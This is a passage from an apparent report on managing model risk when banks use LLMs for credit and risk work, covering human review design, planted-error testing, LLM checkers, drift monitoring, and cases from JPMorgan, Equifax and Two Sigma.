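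One spreadsheet measured how much a rate had changed by dividing the difference between the new and old values by their sum, when it should have divided by their average. If a rate goes from 100 to 102, the correct calculation is 2 ÷ 101, or about 2%, but the spreadsheet calculated 2 ÷ 202, or about 1%. The sum of two numbers is twice their average, so every change came out half as large as it should have. The task force thought this probably halved the measured volatility and lowered VaR, though it couldn't establish by how much or whether the mistake affected every contract.

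The failure was silent because the output still looked like an ordinary VaR. An LLM that writes risk code could easily make the same mistake, and a reviewer could catch it by entering 100 and 102 and checking the answer by hand. Backtesting should also catch an error this large because, under the bell-curve assumption, losses exceed a VaR half the correct size on about 12% of days, or two or three times a month.

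But a backtest is reliable only if the profits and losses it uses are accurate, and the traders influenced those too. Dealers quote a range of prices for such contracts, and the office had normally valued its positions near the middle. The Senate report found that from late January the traders increasingly chose prices within the range that made their losses look smaller. The staff who checked valuations accepted many of these prices because they were still inside the range. The firms on the other side of the trades disputed the valuations, and the disputed amount peaked at $690 million. JPMorgan later reduced its reported first-quarter income by $660 million before tax.

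Other risk measures gave plenty of warning. The office breached its risk limits more than 330 times between January and April, according to the Senate report. One measure that looked a year ahead projected a possible loss of $6.3 billion, close to the final figure, but a senior manager in the office dismissed it as "garbage". Staff argued that another measure was out of date and kept trading while it was far over its limit. Some of these objections may have had merit, since every risk measure has faults. But people scrutinised the measures that showed high risk much more closely than they did the new VaR model, which showed low risk.

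In May the bank went back to the old model, then restated the office's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million. A correct VaR from the start would have removed one false reassurance, but judging by the response to the other warnings, that might not have been enough.

### When many banks use the same model

If several banks build their forecasts on the same LLM or time-series foundation model, one error can affect all of them at once, whereas JPMorgan's spreadsheet error affected one bank.

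Suppose each of N banks makes a volatility forecast whose error has a standard deviation of σ, and the errors of any two banks have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the average error across all the banks is

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ) / N]

With ten banks, a σ of 0.2 percentage points and unrelated errors, the errors partly cancel and the average is typically off by only 0.06 points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average is typically off by 0.18 points, almost as much as a single bank. When the shared error makes the forecasts too low, every bank's VaR falls, which allows larger positions. When volatility then rises, the banks exceed their limits together and may have to sell at the same time, which pushes prices down further.

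Zhang (2025), in *Trading with the Devil*, applies a similar idea to trading strategies built on time-series foundation models. Training such a model from scratch is expensive, so firms adapt the same pretrained one. Zhang assumes that their signals are therefore broadly similar, and divides each strategy's risk into a part from the shared model and a part from the firm's own adaptations. Spreading money across several such strategies reduces only the second part. The theory is about trading returns and doesn't measure how closely banks' VaR errors would match. Different prompts, data and portfolios could make those errors less alike.

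Banks also shared methods before LLMs. According to research that Gross and colleagues cite, the most common VaR method among international banks was historical simulation, which applies past market moves to today's positions. Those banks shared its main weakness, a slow reaction when volatility changes, but anyone can work out that weakness from the method itself. By contrast, banks that use the same supplier's LLM may discover a shared error only when they all make it. The supplier could also change all their forecasts on the same day with a single update.

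A bank can protect itself by keeping a simple model that has no connection to the supplier, such as GARCH, and investigating large differences between its forecasts and those of the LLM-based model. But the bank can't tell from its own records whether other banks are making the same mistake. Supervisors are better placed to find out, because they can give many banks the same test portfolio and compare the results. They have traditionally used such exercises to find banks whose figures are far from the rest. If most of the banks use the same foundation model, the bank with the unusual figure may be the only one that is right, so supervisors also need to know which model each bank uses.

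## Making human review catch errors

Many of the checks described so far end with a person deciding whether to accept an output. Suppose a lender's LLM prepares 500 loan files a day, each with a table of figures, a memo and a PD, and one officer has to approve them all. In an eight-hour day without breaks, the officer has 58 seconds per file. A memo may make 50 factual claims, which leaves little more than a second for each. If 1% of the files contain an error serious enough to change the decision, the officer will see five of these files a day and will probably approve most of them.

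Giving reviewers more time would help, but even competent, unhurried people miss errors in a machine's work. To help reviewers catch errors, a lender has to understand why people miss them, design the review to address those causes, and measure how many errors the reviewers find.

### Why a competent reviewer approves a bad file

Crosman's *Another potential AI problem* (2026) reports that bank leaders have begun to worry about staff who stop noticing mistakes because the AI is usually right. Joseph Breeden's *Effective Generative AI Model Risk Management* (2025) goes further, calling reliance on a human in the loop one of the great fallacies of AI oversight. Breeden runs an analytics company, and this is a white paper hosted by the University of Edinburgh's business school, so the strength of his argument depends on the experiments behind it.

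Part of the argument is that attention fades. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report the occasional double jump. They missed noticeably more jumps after the first half hour. Breeden cites a later review that found similar declines in air traffic control, industrial inspection and military surveillance, especially under a heavy workload. The decline may be smaller for loan officers because reading a credit file is more varied than watching a clock hand, but clicking through 300 similar memos in a day is fairly close to Mackworth's task.

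The rarity of errors is probably a bigger problem. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for objects in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the objects when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. People who seldom find anything stop searching sooner and need stronger evidence before they report something. Breeden cites a follow-up by Wolfe and colleagues (2013), in which 125 newly trained US airport screeners who searched simulated bags for threats also did worse when threats were rare. A loan officer who spends 20 minutes on each file reads 24 a day and, at an error rate of 1%, sees a file with an error about once every four working days.

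Breeden's other example of this effect is less convincing. In *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts* (See, 2015), 82 inspectors examined 140 nuclear weapon parts and rejected 85% of the defective parts and 35% of the good ones. These rates measure the inspectors' overall accuracy, so they are weak support for the claim that rarer defects are harder to find. They do show that trained inspectors can miss about one defect in seven while also rejecting many good parts.

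Automation bias is a separate problem, because it can affect the first file of the day as much as the last. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023) provides better evidence of it than Breeden's sources, which are an article from a medical insurer and a newspaper report on Tesla's driver assistance. In the study, 27 radiologists rated mammograms that came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Even among very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

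Seeing the answer first also changes what a reviewer does. The food distributor's memo reported a debt service coverage ratio of 1.50 because the LLM had added back a recurring warehouse cost. An officer who starts from the memo can divide $1.5 million by $1.0 million, get 1.50 and miss the error, because the arithmetic is right. If the officer starts from the accounts instead, they have to decide which costs to count, which is the decision the LLM got wrong.

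### What happened when people reviewed lending recommendations

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre published the largest experiment on human review of AI in lending, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, in 2025. About 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions, some with recommendations from an AI system programmed to be fair and others with recommendations from one that discriminated. The professionals were equally likely to follow either system, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination.

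This result is discouraging for any bank that hopes its officers will catch a biased score. It isn't very surprising, because discrimination is a pattern across many applicants, and a single biased recommendation may look reasonable. In interviews afterwards, participants tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the researchers concluded that reviewers need guidance on when to override. The bank therefore has to rely on its matched-application tests before launch to detect bias. The result is less relevant to misread figures, which an officer can find in one file.

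In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen (2019) recruited members of the public online to predict whether borrowers would default and whether criminal defendants would break the terms of their release. They showed participants a statistical model's risk estimate in several ways, such as with an explanation or only after participants had made their own prediction. Some of these versions improved the predictions. But in all of them, participants could not tell how accurate the model or their own predictions were, and they did not rely on the model more when it performed better.

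In a second experiment, reported in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (2021), Green and Chen had 2,140 members of the public act as officials in similar settings, one of which involved government loans for home improvements. Showing them a risk estimate made them more cautious about any given level of risk, which reduced the aid they granted by 8.3%. A PD on the screen may therefore make loan officers refuse more people even if it is accurate, a side effect that a bank could easily overlook. A bank can check for it by comparing approval rates on similar files with and without the PD.

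Members of the public are a poor stand-in for loan officers, who have training and something to lose. None of these experiments asked anyone to find a wrong number in an LLM's memo, and there is little direct evidence on how well people do that. But the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment didn't do obviously better than the public, so a bank would be rash to assume that its own staff would.

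### How many files someone has to read

The cheapest way to give each file more time is to review fewer of them. At 20 minutes per file, reading a day's 500 files would take 167 hours, so the lender would have to employ 21 officers for review alone. Most lenders will read a sample instead, and what they can learn will depend on its size.

Let p be the share of files that are wrong and d the share of wrong files that the reviewer recognises. A randomly chosen file then has a chance of p × d of being wrong and being caught. The chance of catching nothing in n files is (1 − p × d)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one error, the lender has to bring that down to 5%, which requires

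n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p × d)

| Share of files that are wrong | Perfect reviewer (d = 100%) | Reviewer who catches 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 files | 99 files |
| 1% | 299 files | 498 files |
| 0.1% | 2,995 files | 4,992 files |

Reviewing 299 files at 20 minutes each takes about 100 hours, and reviewing 498 takes 166. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the sample is a small fraction of all the files.

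A sample with no reported errors is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the reviewer may have missed some. If a reviewer who catches 60% of errors finds none in 498 files, the lender can be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of its files are wrong. If the reviewer catches only 30%, the lender can be equally confident only that fewer than 2% are wrong. A lender can't interpret the sample without knowing what share of errors the reviewer catches, and few lenders are likely to have measured it.

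Sampling also does little to correct errors in the files outside the sample. When a reviewer finds one bad file, the lender learns that the LLM makes such errors, but somebody then has to search the unsampled files for others.

### Designing the review

Suppose the lender has two officers for this work, who can read 48 of the 500 files each day. If all 48 are picked at random and the officers recognise 60% of the errors in them, they will catch about 0.3 errors a day. The lender can catch more by sending them the files most likely to be wrong. Useful signs include a balance sheet that doesn't balance, an adjustment that lifts the coverage ratio above the minimum, a missing document, and a large gap between the LLM's PD and the one from a conventional model.

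If 40 files chosen this way contain two of the day's five errors, the officers would catch about 1.2 a day, four times as many. The other eight should still be a random sample from the remaining 460, because otherwise the lender would never learn which errors its warning signs miss. Those 460 files contain only three errors, so at eight files a day the officers would need about 96 working days to have a 95% chance of catching one.

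Choosing files by the LLM's confidence misses silent failures, in which the LLM is wrong but its confidence is high. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation among the major economies, gives a low confidence score as an example of when a person should step in. Choosing only the PDs close to the 5% limit can also miss errors. If the LLM reads thousands as millions, a struggling business may get a PD of 0.5%, too far below the limit to be chosen.

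The display should make it easy for the officer to disagree with the model's output. It should show each important figure next to the original page, with the column heading and the note on units visible. The figures that most affect the decision should appear first. The memo can come last, since it is the part most likely to persuade the officer that the figures make sense.

Reasonable evidence supports having the reviewer judge first. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested ways of making people think before accepting an AI recommendation, including asking for their own decision first. Among 199 participants, these designs reduced overreliance more than explaining the recommendation did. Participants liked the most effective designs least, so a bank that chooses its review screen by officers' preferences may pick a less effective one. Green and Chen's results suggest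 that judging first won't teach officers when to trust the model.

An officer should first be asked for the coverage ratio and the main threat to repayment, because an officer can judge both. If asked for the PD, the officer would guess and then abandon the guess. For the distributor, the officer would enter a coverage ratio of 1.20, the screen would then show the LLM's 1.50, and the two figures would have to be reconciled before anyone could approve the loan.

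In a 20-minute review, an officer might spend ten minutes on the accounts, six on differences from the LLM's version and four on recording the decision. Keeping the full 20 minutes on busy days matters more than the exact split. If applications double and officers still have to clear the queue by evening, they will halve the time per file without anyone deciding that they should. The lender can prevent this by capping each officer at 24 files a day and letting the queue grow until it adds staff or slows its lending.

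Reviewers also need the authority to reject a model's output, even if they lack the authority to reject a loan. A junior officer who cannot turn down the distributor should still be able to send back a memo that treats a recurring cost as a one-off. If only a senior manager can send memos back, the junior officer will report only the errors they are certain of, and many real errors are first noticed as a vague doubt. A bonus based on files completed per day also discourages officers from looking for mistakes, because finding one slows them down and reduces their pay. The FSB says reviewers need an incentive to intervene, and suggests performance measures that reward the quality of their decisions.

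### Planted errors, and why few overrides prove little

Banks often count how many of an LLM's recommendations their officers change, but a low count is ambiguous. In each row of this table, officers review 10,000 files and override 60 of them, all correctly:

| Files that are wrong | Share the officers catch | Overrides | Wrong files approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 100% | 60 | 0 |
| 100 | 60% | 60 | 40 |
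| 600 | 10% | 60 | 540 |

The override rate is 0.6% in every case. Only the catch rate distinguishes an excellent review from a worthless one, and the bank's ordinary records don't show it because nobody logs unnoticed errors. The FSB recommends investigating reviewers who consistently approve an agent's recommendations, and also those who override so often that the system itself must be at fault. Both groups are worth investigating, but an unusual override rate alone doesn't show how well a reviewer catches errors.

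Crowell & Moring's *OCC’s AI Examiner Framework* (2026) advises banks that they may have to substantiate the human oversight they rely on, and that records of approvals and interventions can help show whether it was effective. A log of 9,940 approvals shows only that a reviewer was present. To show that the reviewer would have noticed an error, the bank has to deliberately include errors in the material they review.

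A lender can plant errors in the files its officers review, much as airports project images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. It can take an old file, change one thing and add it to the queue as a fictional applicant. The change should copy an error the LLM has made before, such as taking revenue from last year's column. Officers should know that the lender plants errors, but not which files contain them. The lending system must block any decision on a planted file, and the file's figures must stay out of the data used to monitor the model.

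With two planted files a day among the 48, the lender has 50 results after five weeks. If the officers catch 30, the estimated catch rate is 60%, with a margin of error from about 46% to 73%. That is precise enough to tell a working review from a nominal one, but too rough to rank two officers who have each seen 25 planted files.

The lender can then correct its other numbers:

Estimated wrong files = wrong files found / catch rate

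If officers catch 60% of planted errors and find three real ones, there were probably about five real errors in total. This estimate is reliable only if the planted errors resemble real ones. Officers may catch nearly every revenue figure that is wrong by a factor of 1,000 but almost no recurring costs disguised as one-offs, so the lender should calculate a separate catch rate for each type of error.

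The lender also has to count false alarms, because a reviewer can catch every planted error by rejecting everything. The inspectors in See's study were cautious enough to reject 35% of good parts. If officers rejected good files at the same rate, they would wrongly send back about 16 of the 48 files each day. The lender can measure this rate by adding some old files that several people have already checked and found correct.

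Planted errors may improve review as well as measure it. In the airport experiment, screeners searched one batch of bags, half of which contained a threat, and learned after each bag whether they had been right. Afterwards they found more of the rare threats than before. A loan officer could start the week with ten practice files, five of them containing errors, and see the answers immediately. Nobody knows how long the benefit would last for credit files, but the lender could use its own planted errors to check whether there is any benefit.

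### Using a second model as the checker

A second LLM can read all 500 files without getting bored, and it costs far less than 21 officers. Supervisors accept the idea in principle. According to Greenberg Traurig, the OCC's framework mentions testing in which one LLM evaluates another's output. The FSB calls it "AI-in-the-loop" when AI raises alerts and people respond, and expects that firms may need this as they use more AI systems.

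Breeden makes the most concrete proposal. Asking a second LLM whether a message is ethical leaves it to decide what ethical means, and it may share the first model's blind spots. People should instead write a list of statements that must be true of every acceptable output. The second LLM compares each output with each statement, files the ones that pass and sends the doubtful ones to a person. Breeden had messages to customers in mind, but a credit team could write similar statements for its memos:

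- Revenue comes from the column for the latest financial year.
- No cost added back as a one-off resembles a cost in the previous two years' accounts.
- The coverage ratio uses the loan agreement's own definition of cash flow.
- Every document that the memo calls missing is absent from the file.

Specific statements like these work better than "Check this memo for errors". The second statement on the list would give the checker a fair chance of catching the distributor's warehouse cost. But the list covers only errors somebody has thought of, and it can't help if both models misread the same page. If both read a blurred 1 as a 7, the checker will confirm the wrong revenue figure against the original document.

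Different models share errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 LLMs and found that, on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time. If the questions had four options, chance alone would produce about 33%. The overlap was greater between models from the same company, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. Using a checking model from another supplier therefore helps banks less than it used to seem.

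Errors shared by the LLM and the model that checks its work can greatly weaken a review. Suppose the LLM prepares 10,000 files, of which 100 are wrong. The checking model catches 80% of the errors that only the LLM makes but 10% of those both models make, and it wrongly flags 5% of the good files. An officer then reads the flagged files and recognises 60% of the errors in them.

| | No shared errors | Half the errors shared |
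|---|---|---|
| Wrong files flagged | 80 | 45 |
| Good files flagged | 495 | 495 |
| Share of flagged files that are wrong | 14% | 8% |
| Wrong files the officer catches | 48 | 27 |
| Wrong files approved | 52 | 73 |

Even in the better case, more than half the wrong files get through, because the checker and then the officer must both notice an error before it is corrected. An officer who read all 10,000 files with the same skill would catch 60 wrong files, but would need about 3,300 hours instead of 192. Using the checker therefore catches a fifth fewer wrong files but takes 94% fewer hours, which many lenders would accept.

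The officer might also do better than 60%. When 14% of the queue is wrong, an officer who reads 24 files daily comes across three or four errors a day instead of one every four days, and the experiments on rare targets suggest that this would keep people more alert. But an officer who knows that the checker has passed a file has a new reason to trust it. This automation bias towards the checker makes the random sample of unflagged files more important, and those files should look the same on screen as the flagged ones.

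A lender can make the checking model less dependent on the first model. The checking model should work from the original documents, not the first model's table, and should produce its own figure before it receives the first model's figure. A person can check the few figures that decide the loan against the source page.

Planted errors can also test the checker, but they will probably overstate how well it works. A person who changes $14.1 million to $12.9 million creates an error that neither model was likely to make, so the checker reads the page correctly and spots the difference. The errors to worry about come from the first model's weaknesses. The lender should therefore also test the checker on real mistakes that its officers and customers have found, though these won't include mistakes that everybody missed. The poor performance of LLM reviewers described earlier is a reason to run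 this test before cutting any officer's hours.

### The regulators' disagreement over human-in-the-loop

Regulators have started to disagree in public about how much a reviewer can do. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported in May 2026 that officials from the Bank of England and the FSB thought it more important to keep somebody accountable overall than to keep a human in the loop. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in June that relying on a human in the loop for everything an agent does is "unlikely to be realistic" (Seers, 2026). She also signalled that agents might need their own rules, after the Bank had insisted for years that its existing framework was enough.

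Firms made similar points to the Bank at roundtables in late 2025 (summarised in Bank of England, 2026). Several participants wanted risk management to put more weight on testing, monitoring and limits on what a whole system can do. They also doubted that banks could keep validating every model by understanding its inner workings. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record one member's view that errors may become hard to detect as AI spreads, so firms may have to monitor the parts of a system in real time and not just its outputs. These views come from people whose firms would save money on reviewers, but the workload figures above lend them some support.

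According to National Law Review, the OCC's November framework requires a reviewer with the expertise, information, authority and capacity to evaluate an output and to reject, change or halt it. Greenberg Traurig adds that a high volume of approvals, or too little time to intervene, may undermine review as a control. The European Banking Authority, which writes rules for banks in the EU, is firmer about lending. Its head of digital finance, Ruta Merkeviciute, said that people should check AI credit assessments at many points in the process, including the end (The Business Times' *Bank CEOs’ AI obsession collides with warning from watchdogs*).

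There is a good argument for the early checks. If an officer confirms the revenue figure as soon as the LLM extracts it, they can correct a misreading before it affects the ratio, the PD and the memo. By the end of the process, all three reflect the same mistake and so agree with one another. Spending three minutes on each of 500 files a day takes 25 hours, or the work of about three officers.

The OCC and the British officials differ more in tone than in substance. An officer with 58 seconds per file fails the OCC's test on capacity, and is also the kind of reviewer the British officials have in mind. They disagree mainly about the remedy. The OCC describes how to make the review effective, whereas the officials would rather rely on accountability for the whole process. Accountability is necessary, but a reviewer still has to find the wrong column in a balance sheet. Accountability works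 by giving a senior person a reason to pay for enough reviewers, or to stop the bank from taking more applications than the reviewers can read.

The FSB's June draft listed misconceptions that weaken oversight, including the belief that human involvement ensures it is effective. The draft also described real-time monitoring of agents' decisions as impractical at scale. After consultation, the FSB put more emphasis on people in its final guidance of 15 October. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that the FSB calls more intensive human oversight critical for higher-risk uses and tells firms to set clear triggers for when an agent must ask for approval. The FSB also dropped a suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees", and warned instead that agents may interpret their goals in unexpected ways.

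Triggers seem the right compromise, and how many decisions they send to people should depend on the job. For the PD scorer, officers have time to spend 20 minutes on each loan where an error is likely or expensive. For the agent that resets business credit limits overnight, reviewing 10,000 changes would take about 160 hours even at 58 seconds each, and officers would catch little at that speed. The bank could let small changes through and require approval for any increase above, say, $25,000. Two officers can read 40 such requests properly the next morning, before the new limits take effect. But if there are 900, the threshold is too low for the bank's staff, and officers will soon approve them all without reading them properly.

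## Watching a live model, stopping it and correcting its decisions

Suppose the example bank's PD score passes every test in January and officers start using it. By June the PDs may come from a system the validators never tested, even though nobody at the bank asked for a new model. The officers may not notice, because each file still looks normal. The bank needs other ways to detect the change, and a plan for the loans it decided before detecting it.

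### What can change after approval

The borrowers may change. For example, a new broker might start sending applications from restaurants under two years old, when most of the test loans went to older firms. The economy can also change while applicants look the same. If fuel prices double, a distributor with a coverage ratio of 1.30 becomes a worse risk.

Other changes happen inside the system. Someone may add a sentence to the prompt to fix a formatting problem and accidentally shift the PDs. Many systems also retrieve documents, such as industry reports, and add passages from them to the prompt. If a pessimistic report on restaurants replaces last year's optimistic one, every restaurant's PD may rise overnight. A change by the supplier is the hardest to notice, because the supplier can replace the LLM behind a product without changing the product's name or screen.

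*Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual approach to monitoring doesn't suit LLMs. The paper is about hospitals, but most of its argument also applies to banks. Developers train a conventional model for one task on one population, so they expect it to get worse as that population changes. Nobody trained the LLM on the bank's borrowers, so there is less reason to expect a gradual decline. Its performance is more likely to vary with the prompt, the setting and how current its knowledge is. The paper contains no measurements, and its argument only partly applies to a PD score, because the bank fitted the score's calibration curve to its own past loans and that curve will get worse as borrowers change, like any conventional model.

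In *Model Risk Management for Large Language Models in Financial Services*, Joseph Breeden argues that monitoring has to become more important at banks, whose model risk teams have so far concentrated on validation.

The bank can ask its vendor for notice of any model change, as well as for a fixed version. The OCC's November framework covers whether vendors must give such notice, according to PYMNTS's *OCC Gives Bank Examiners a New Playbook for Reviewing AI* (2026). A notice clause helps, but the vendor may rent its LLM from another company and learn of a change late or never, so the bank must also be able to detect changes itself.

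### Warning signs in the order they arrive

| Available | Signal | Example of a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Same day | Input checks | Twice as many files as usual lack a tax return |
| Next morning | Replay set | 15 of 300 stored files get a new recommendation |
| After a few hundred applications | Stability index | Many more applicants than usual score as low risk |
| Within weeks | Officers' corrections and overrides | Corrections to revenue figures triple |
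| Two to four months | Early arrears | Twice as many new borrowers as usual are 30 days late |
| Four months to over a year | Defaults | 300 defaults where the bank expected 200 |

The early signals show that something has changed, but not whether the PDs are now wrong. Tax returns could be missing because the upload page is broken, or just because the filing deadline was extended. Defaults show whether the PDs were wrong, but they arrive last. For market risk, VaR exceptions provide the same kind of check and can arrive the next day.

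Early arrears are a useful compromise. If the bank makes 800 loans a month and 1% of borrowers normally fall 30 days behind within four months, it expects eight such borrowers from each month's loans. If it finds 16, chance is an unlikely explanation, because 16 or more would occur by chance in fewer than one month in 100.

Officers' corrections are harder to interpret, because a fall in their number could mean either better outputs or weaker reviews. As with overrides, the bank needs to plant errors and check whether officers catch them to tell which.

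Kellogg and colleagues suggest combining signals from all the tasks that use the same ability of an LLM. Suppose the example bank has three tools that read accounts with the same LLM, and each normally misreads four numbers a month. This month each misreads seven. A single tool would make seven or more errors by chance in about one month in nine, so its owner would probably do nothing. Together, the tools made 21 errors instead of the usual 12, which would happen by chance in only about 1% of months. The bank can notice this only if someone sees all three sets of results.

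### What the stability index measures

The population stability index compares the share of applicants in each score band with the share that the bank expected when it approved the model:

Population stability index = Σ (actual share − expected share) × ln(actual share / expected share)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The two factors in a band's term are both positive if its share grows and both negative if it shrinks, so their product is positive either way. Every change therefore adds to the total, and a rise in one band can't cancel a fall in another.

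| PD band | Expected share | Actual share | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2% | 20% | 30% | 0.10 × ln(30/20) = 0.041 |
| 2% to 5% | 60% | 50% | −0.10 × ln(50/60) = 0.018 |
| Above 5% | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Index | | | 0.059 |

Banks usually treat an index below 0.10 as stable, so 0.059 would raise no alarm. But whether the bank should be concerned depends on what caused the shift. If the bank has attracted safer borrowers, the shift is good news. Suppose instead a supplier's update has moved 1,000 of 10,000 applicants from the middle band, where the average PD is 2.5%, to the lowest, where it is 1%. If their true risk hasn't changed and the bank lends each of them $50,000, it understates expected loss by about $337,500.

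The customary limit is also the same for any number of applicants. With 60 applicants in three bands, chance alone would push the index above 0.10 about one time in 20. With 10,000, chance would almost never push it above 0.002, so an index of 0.059 is clear evidence of a real change. A large lender should therefore investigate at values well below 0.10.

A more serious weakness is that the index ignores who is in each band. Suppose an update moves 1,000 applicants from the lowest-risk band to the highest, and another 1,000 from the highest to the lowest. The shares are still 20%, 60% and 20%, so the index is zero, but the bank now refuses 1,000 safe borrowers and approves 1,000 risky ones. If the risky borrowers have a true average PD of 6.5% but their scores imply 1%, the bank understates expected loss on their loans by $1.24 million.

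### How a replay set catches the reshuffle

A replay set is a fixed set of past cases that the bank runs again after each change. The bank might store 300 complete files, with the original documents and the probabilities of default that the approved model produced. If an update moved a fifth of applicants to a different band, about 60 of the 300 files would change band too. The bank would detect this at once because it compares each file's new result with its earlier one.

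The bank won't always know when something has changed, so it should run the set every night. Suppose about six of the 300 recommendations normally change from run to run even when nothing else has changed. If the bank investigates whenever 12 or more change, it can expect about five false alarms in 250 nightly runs. If it raises that threshold to 15, it can expect about one every three years. The bank should also track the average change in PD, since an update that lowered every PD by a tenth might move only a few files across the 5% limit.

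If the results have shifted, the bank can find the cause by changing one thing at a time. It runs the stored files first with the approved prompt and the passages that the system originally retrieved, then with today's prompt, and finally with both today's prompt and today's documents. If the PDs change in the first run, the cause is probably the supplier's model, and if they change only in the last, the cause is the documents.

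Some of the files should be hard to read, some should be close to the 5% limit, and some should have mistakes that officers have caught, such as the distributor's recurring warehouse cost. The bank should add new types of borrower as they appear. Even then, a replay set can't reveal a change in the economy, because its borrowers and their accounts stay the same. Only arrears and defaults can show that similar borrowers have become riskier.

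### Equifax's wrong credit scores

Equifax, one of the three large US credit bureaus, sold wrong credit scores for about three weeks in 2022. No LLM was involved, but a live credit model can fail in the same way after a routine change.

According to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2025), Equifax changed the code on a scoring server on 17 March 2022. Some models on that server used inputs that depend on the date, such as whether a consumer had ever been 60 days late on a credit card. The change made the server calculate these inputs from a fixed date instead of the current one. The CFPB found that Equifax had put "test code" into live use. The server kept producing scores, so lenders had no obvious sign of the error.

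Equifax found that more than 600,000 people received scores at least 10 points too low, including 139,000 whose scores fell by 25 points or more. Thousands may have received worse credit terms. A letter from Senator Warren's office cites a big bank where 18% of applicants had scores that were wrong by an average of 8 points. On a scale from 300 to 850, an error of that size would move few people from one wide score band to another, so the bank's stability index might have stayed close to zero.

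Equifax found the fault itself, and fairly quickly. It began investigating on 22 March, five days after the change, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Assurance of Voluntary Compliance* (2024), a settlement with the company. It fixed part of the problem on 6 April and the rest on 8 April. The *Open Letter from Mark Begor*, Equifax's chief executive, dates the discovery to April. Both accounts could be right if Equifax saw odd scores in March but didn't find the cause until April. Seventeen of the fault's 22 days came after the investigation began, so detecting it sooner could have shortened it by five days at most. Withdrawing the affected models on 22 March would have prevented most of the wrong scores.

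A replay set could have caught the error on the first day, but only if testers ran it on the live server and let the server supply the date. Testers often use a fixed date to get the same result each time, which here might have hidden the error. A lender could have found the error independently by comparing Equifax's scores with another bureau's for the same applicants and looking for a sudden change in the gap.

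Finding the people affected took much longer than repairing the code. Equifax was still telling lenders about the problem in late May, seven weeks after the repair, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Equifax Telling Lenders Of Potential Errors In Credit Scores* (2022). Equifax estimated that about 51,000 Pennsylvanians had received lower scores, but this excluded an unknown number whose scores came from "soft" enquiries, which don't appear on a credit report.

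The Pennsylvania settlement required Equifax to keep reimbursing lenders so that they could compensate borrowers. It covered requests received by the end of 2024. The CFPB's order requires Equifax to review, before release, any change that could materially affect consumers' files, and to monitor the results of every change afterwards. In August 2026 a judge gave preliminary approval to a $100 million settlement covering about 4 million people, according to *Landmark $100 Million Settlement Reached in Equifax Credit Score Misreporting Class Action* (2026) by Gibbs Mura, which represents the consumers. Equifax denies wrongdoing.

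### Unauthorised changes at Two Sigma

The Equifax fault was introduced in a software release that reviewers had a chance to inspect. At the investment firm Two Sigma, however, an employee changed live models without permission.

Two Sigma uses computer models to make investment decisions for its clients. According to the SEC, the US securities regulator, employees recognised by March 2019 that some of these models had weaknesses that could hurt clients' returns, but the firm didn't address them until August 2023. In a 2025 order, the SEC found that the firm had no written policies to deal with the weaknesses. It also found that the firm failed to supervise an employee who made unauthorised changes to more than a dozen models, which then made investment decisions based on those changes. Two Sigma repaid $165 million to the affected funds and accounts and agreed to pay $90 million in penalties.

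Prosecutors later charged the employee with fraud and money laundering. According to Foley & Lardner's *Parallel SEC Criminal Actions Have Not Gone Away* (2025), when Two Sigma itself uncovered the scheme, the employee allegedly altered the models' parameters again to hide the earlier changes. Two Sigma's staff had noticed the weakness years before the firm acted on it.

The most direct control would have been to prevent model builders from changing live models on their own. A nightly comparison of the live settings with an approved copy would have exposed any change by the next morning, if the employee couldn't also edit the copy. Software can make this comparison using a fingerprint, a short code calculated from a file's contents. Changing even one character in the file changes the code.

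An LLM system has many settings that deserve the same protection, including the prompt, the retrieved documents, the curve that adjusts the PDs and the 5% limit. The prompt is particularly exposed because it is written in ordinary English, and someone who would never touch a risk model's code may feel free to improve the prompt's wording. The bank can fingerprint everything it holds itself but usually can't fingerprint a supplier's LLM, so it also needs the replay set.

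### Who can stop the model, and what replaces it

The bank should decide in advance how it will respond to each warning. For example, if 12 recommendations in the replay set change, someone investigates that morning. If 15 change, officers stop using the score until someone has explained why. Without such rules, people who want to keep lending can treat each warning as a special case, as JPMorgan's staff did in 2012.

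It is often cheaper to stop the model first and investigate afterwards. Suppose the bank makes 40 of these loans each working day. If a fault makes the model estimate a PD of 2% when the true PD is 3%, the bank again understates expected loss by $225 per loan, or $9,000 a day. Officers need about 13 hours to read 40 files without the score, and if the alarm is false, the bank loses little more than that time.

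The person watching the model should be able to suspend it without asking the head of lending, who has targets to meet. Somebody else should have to approve restarting it. The suspension also has to cover every process that uses the model's output. If the bank removes the PD from the officers' screen but still automatically refuses applicants with PDs above 8%, it will go on rejecting people based on a faulty score. The bank should also hold any unsent offers and refusal letters.

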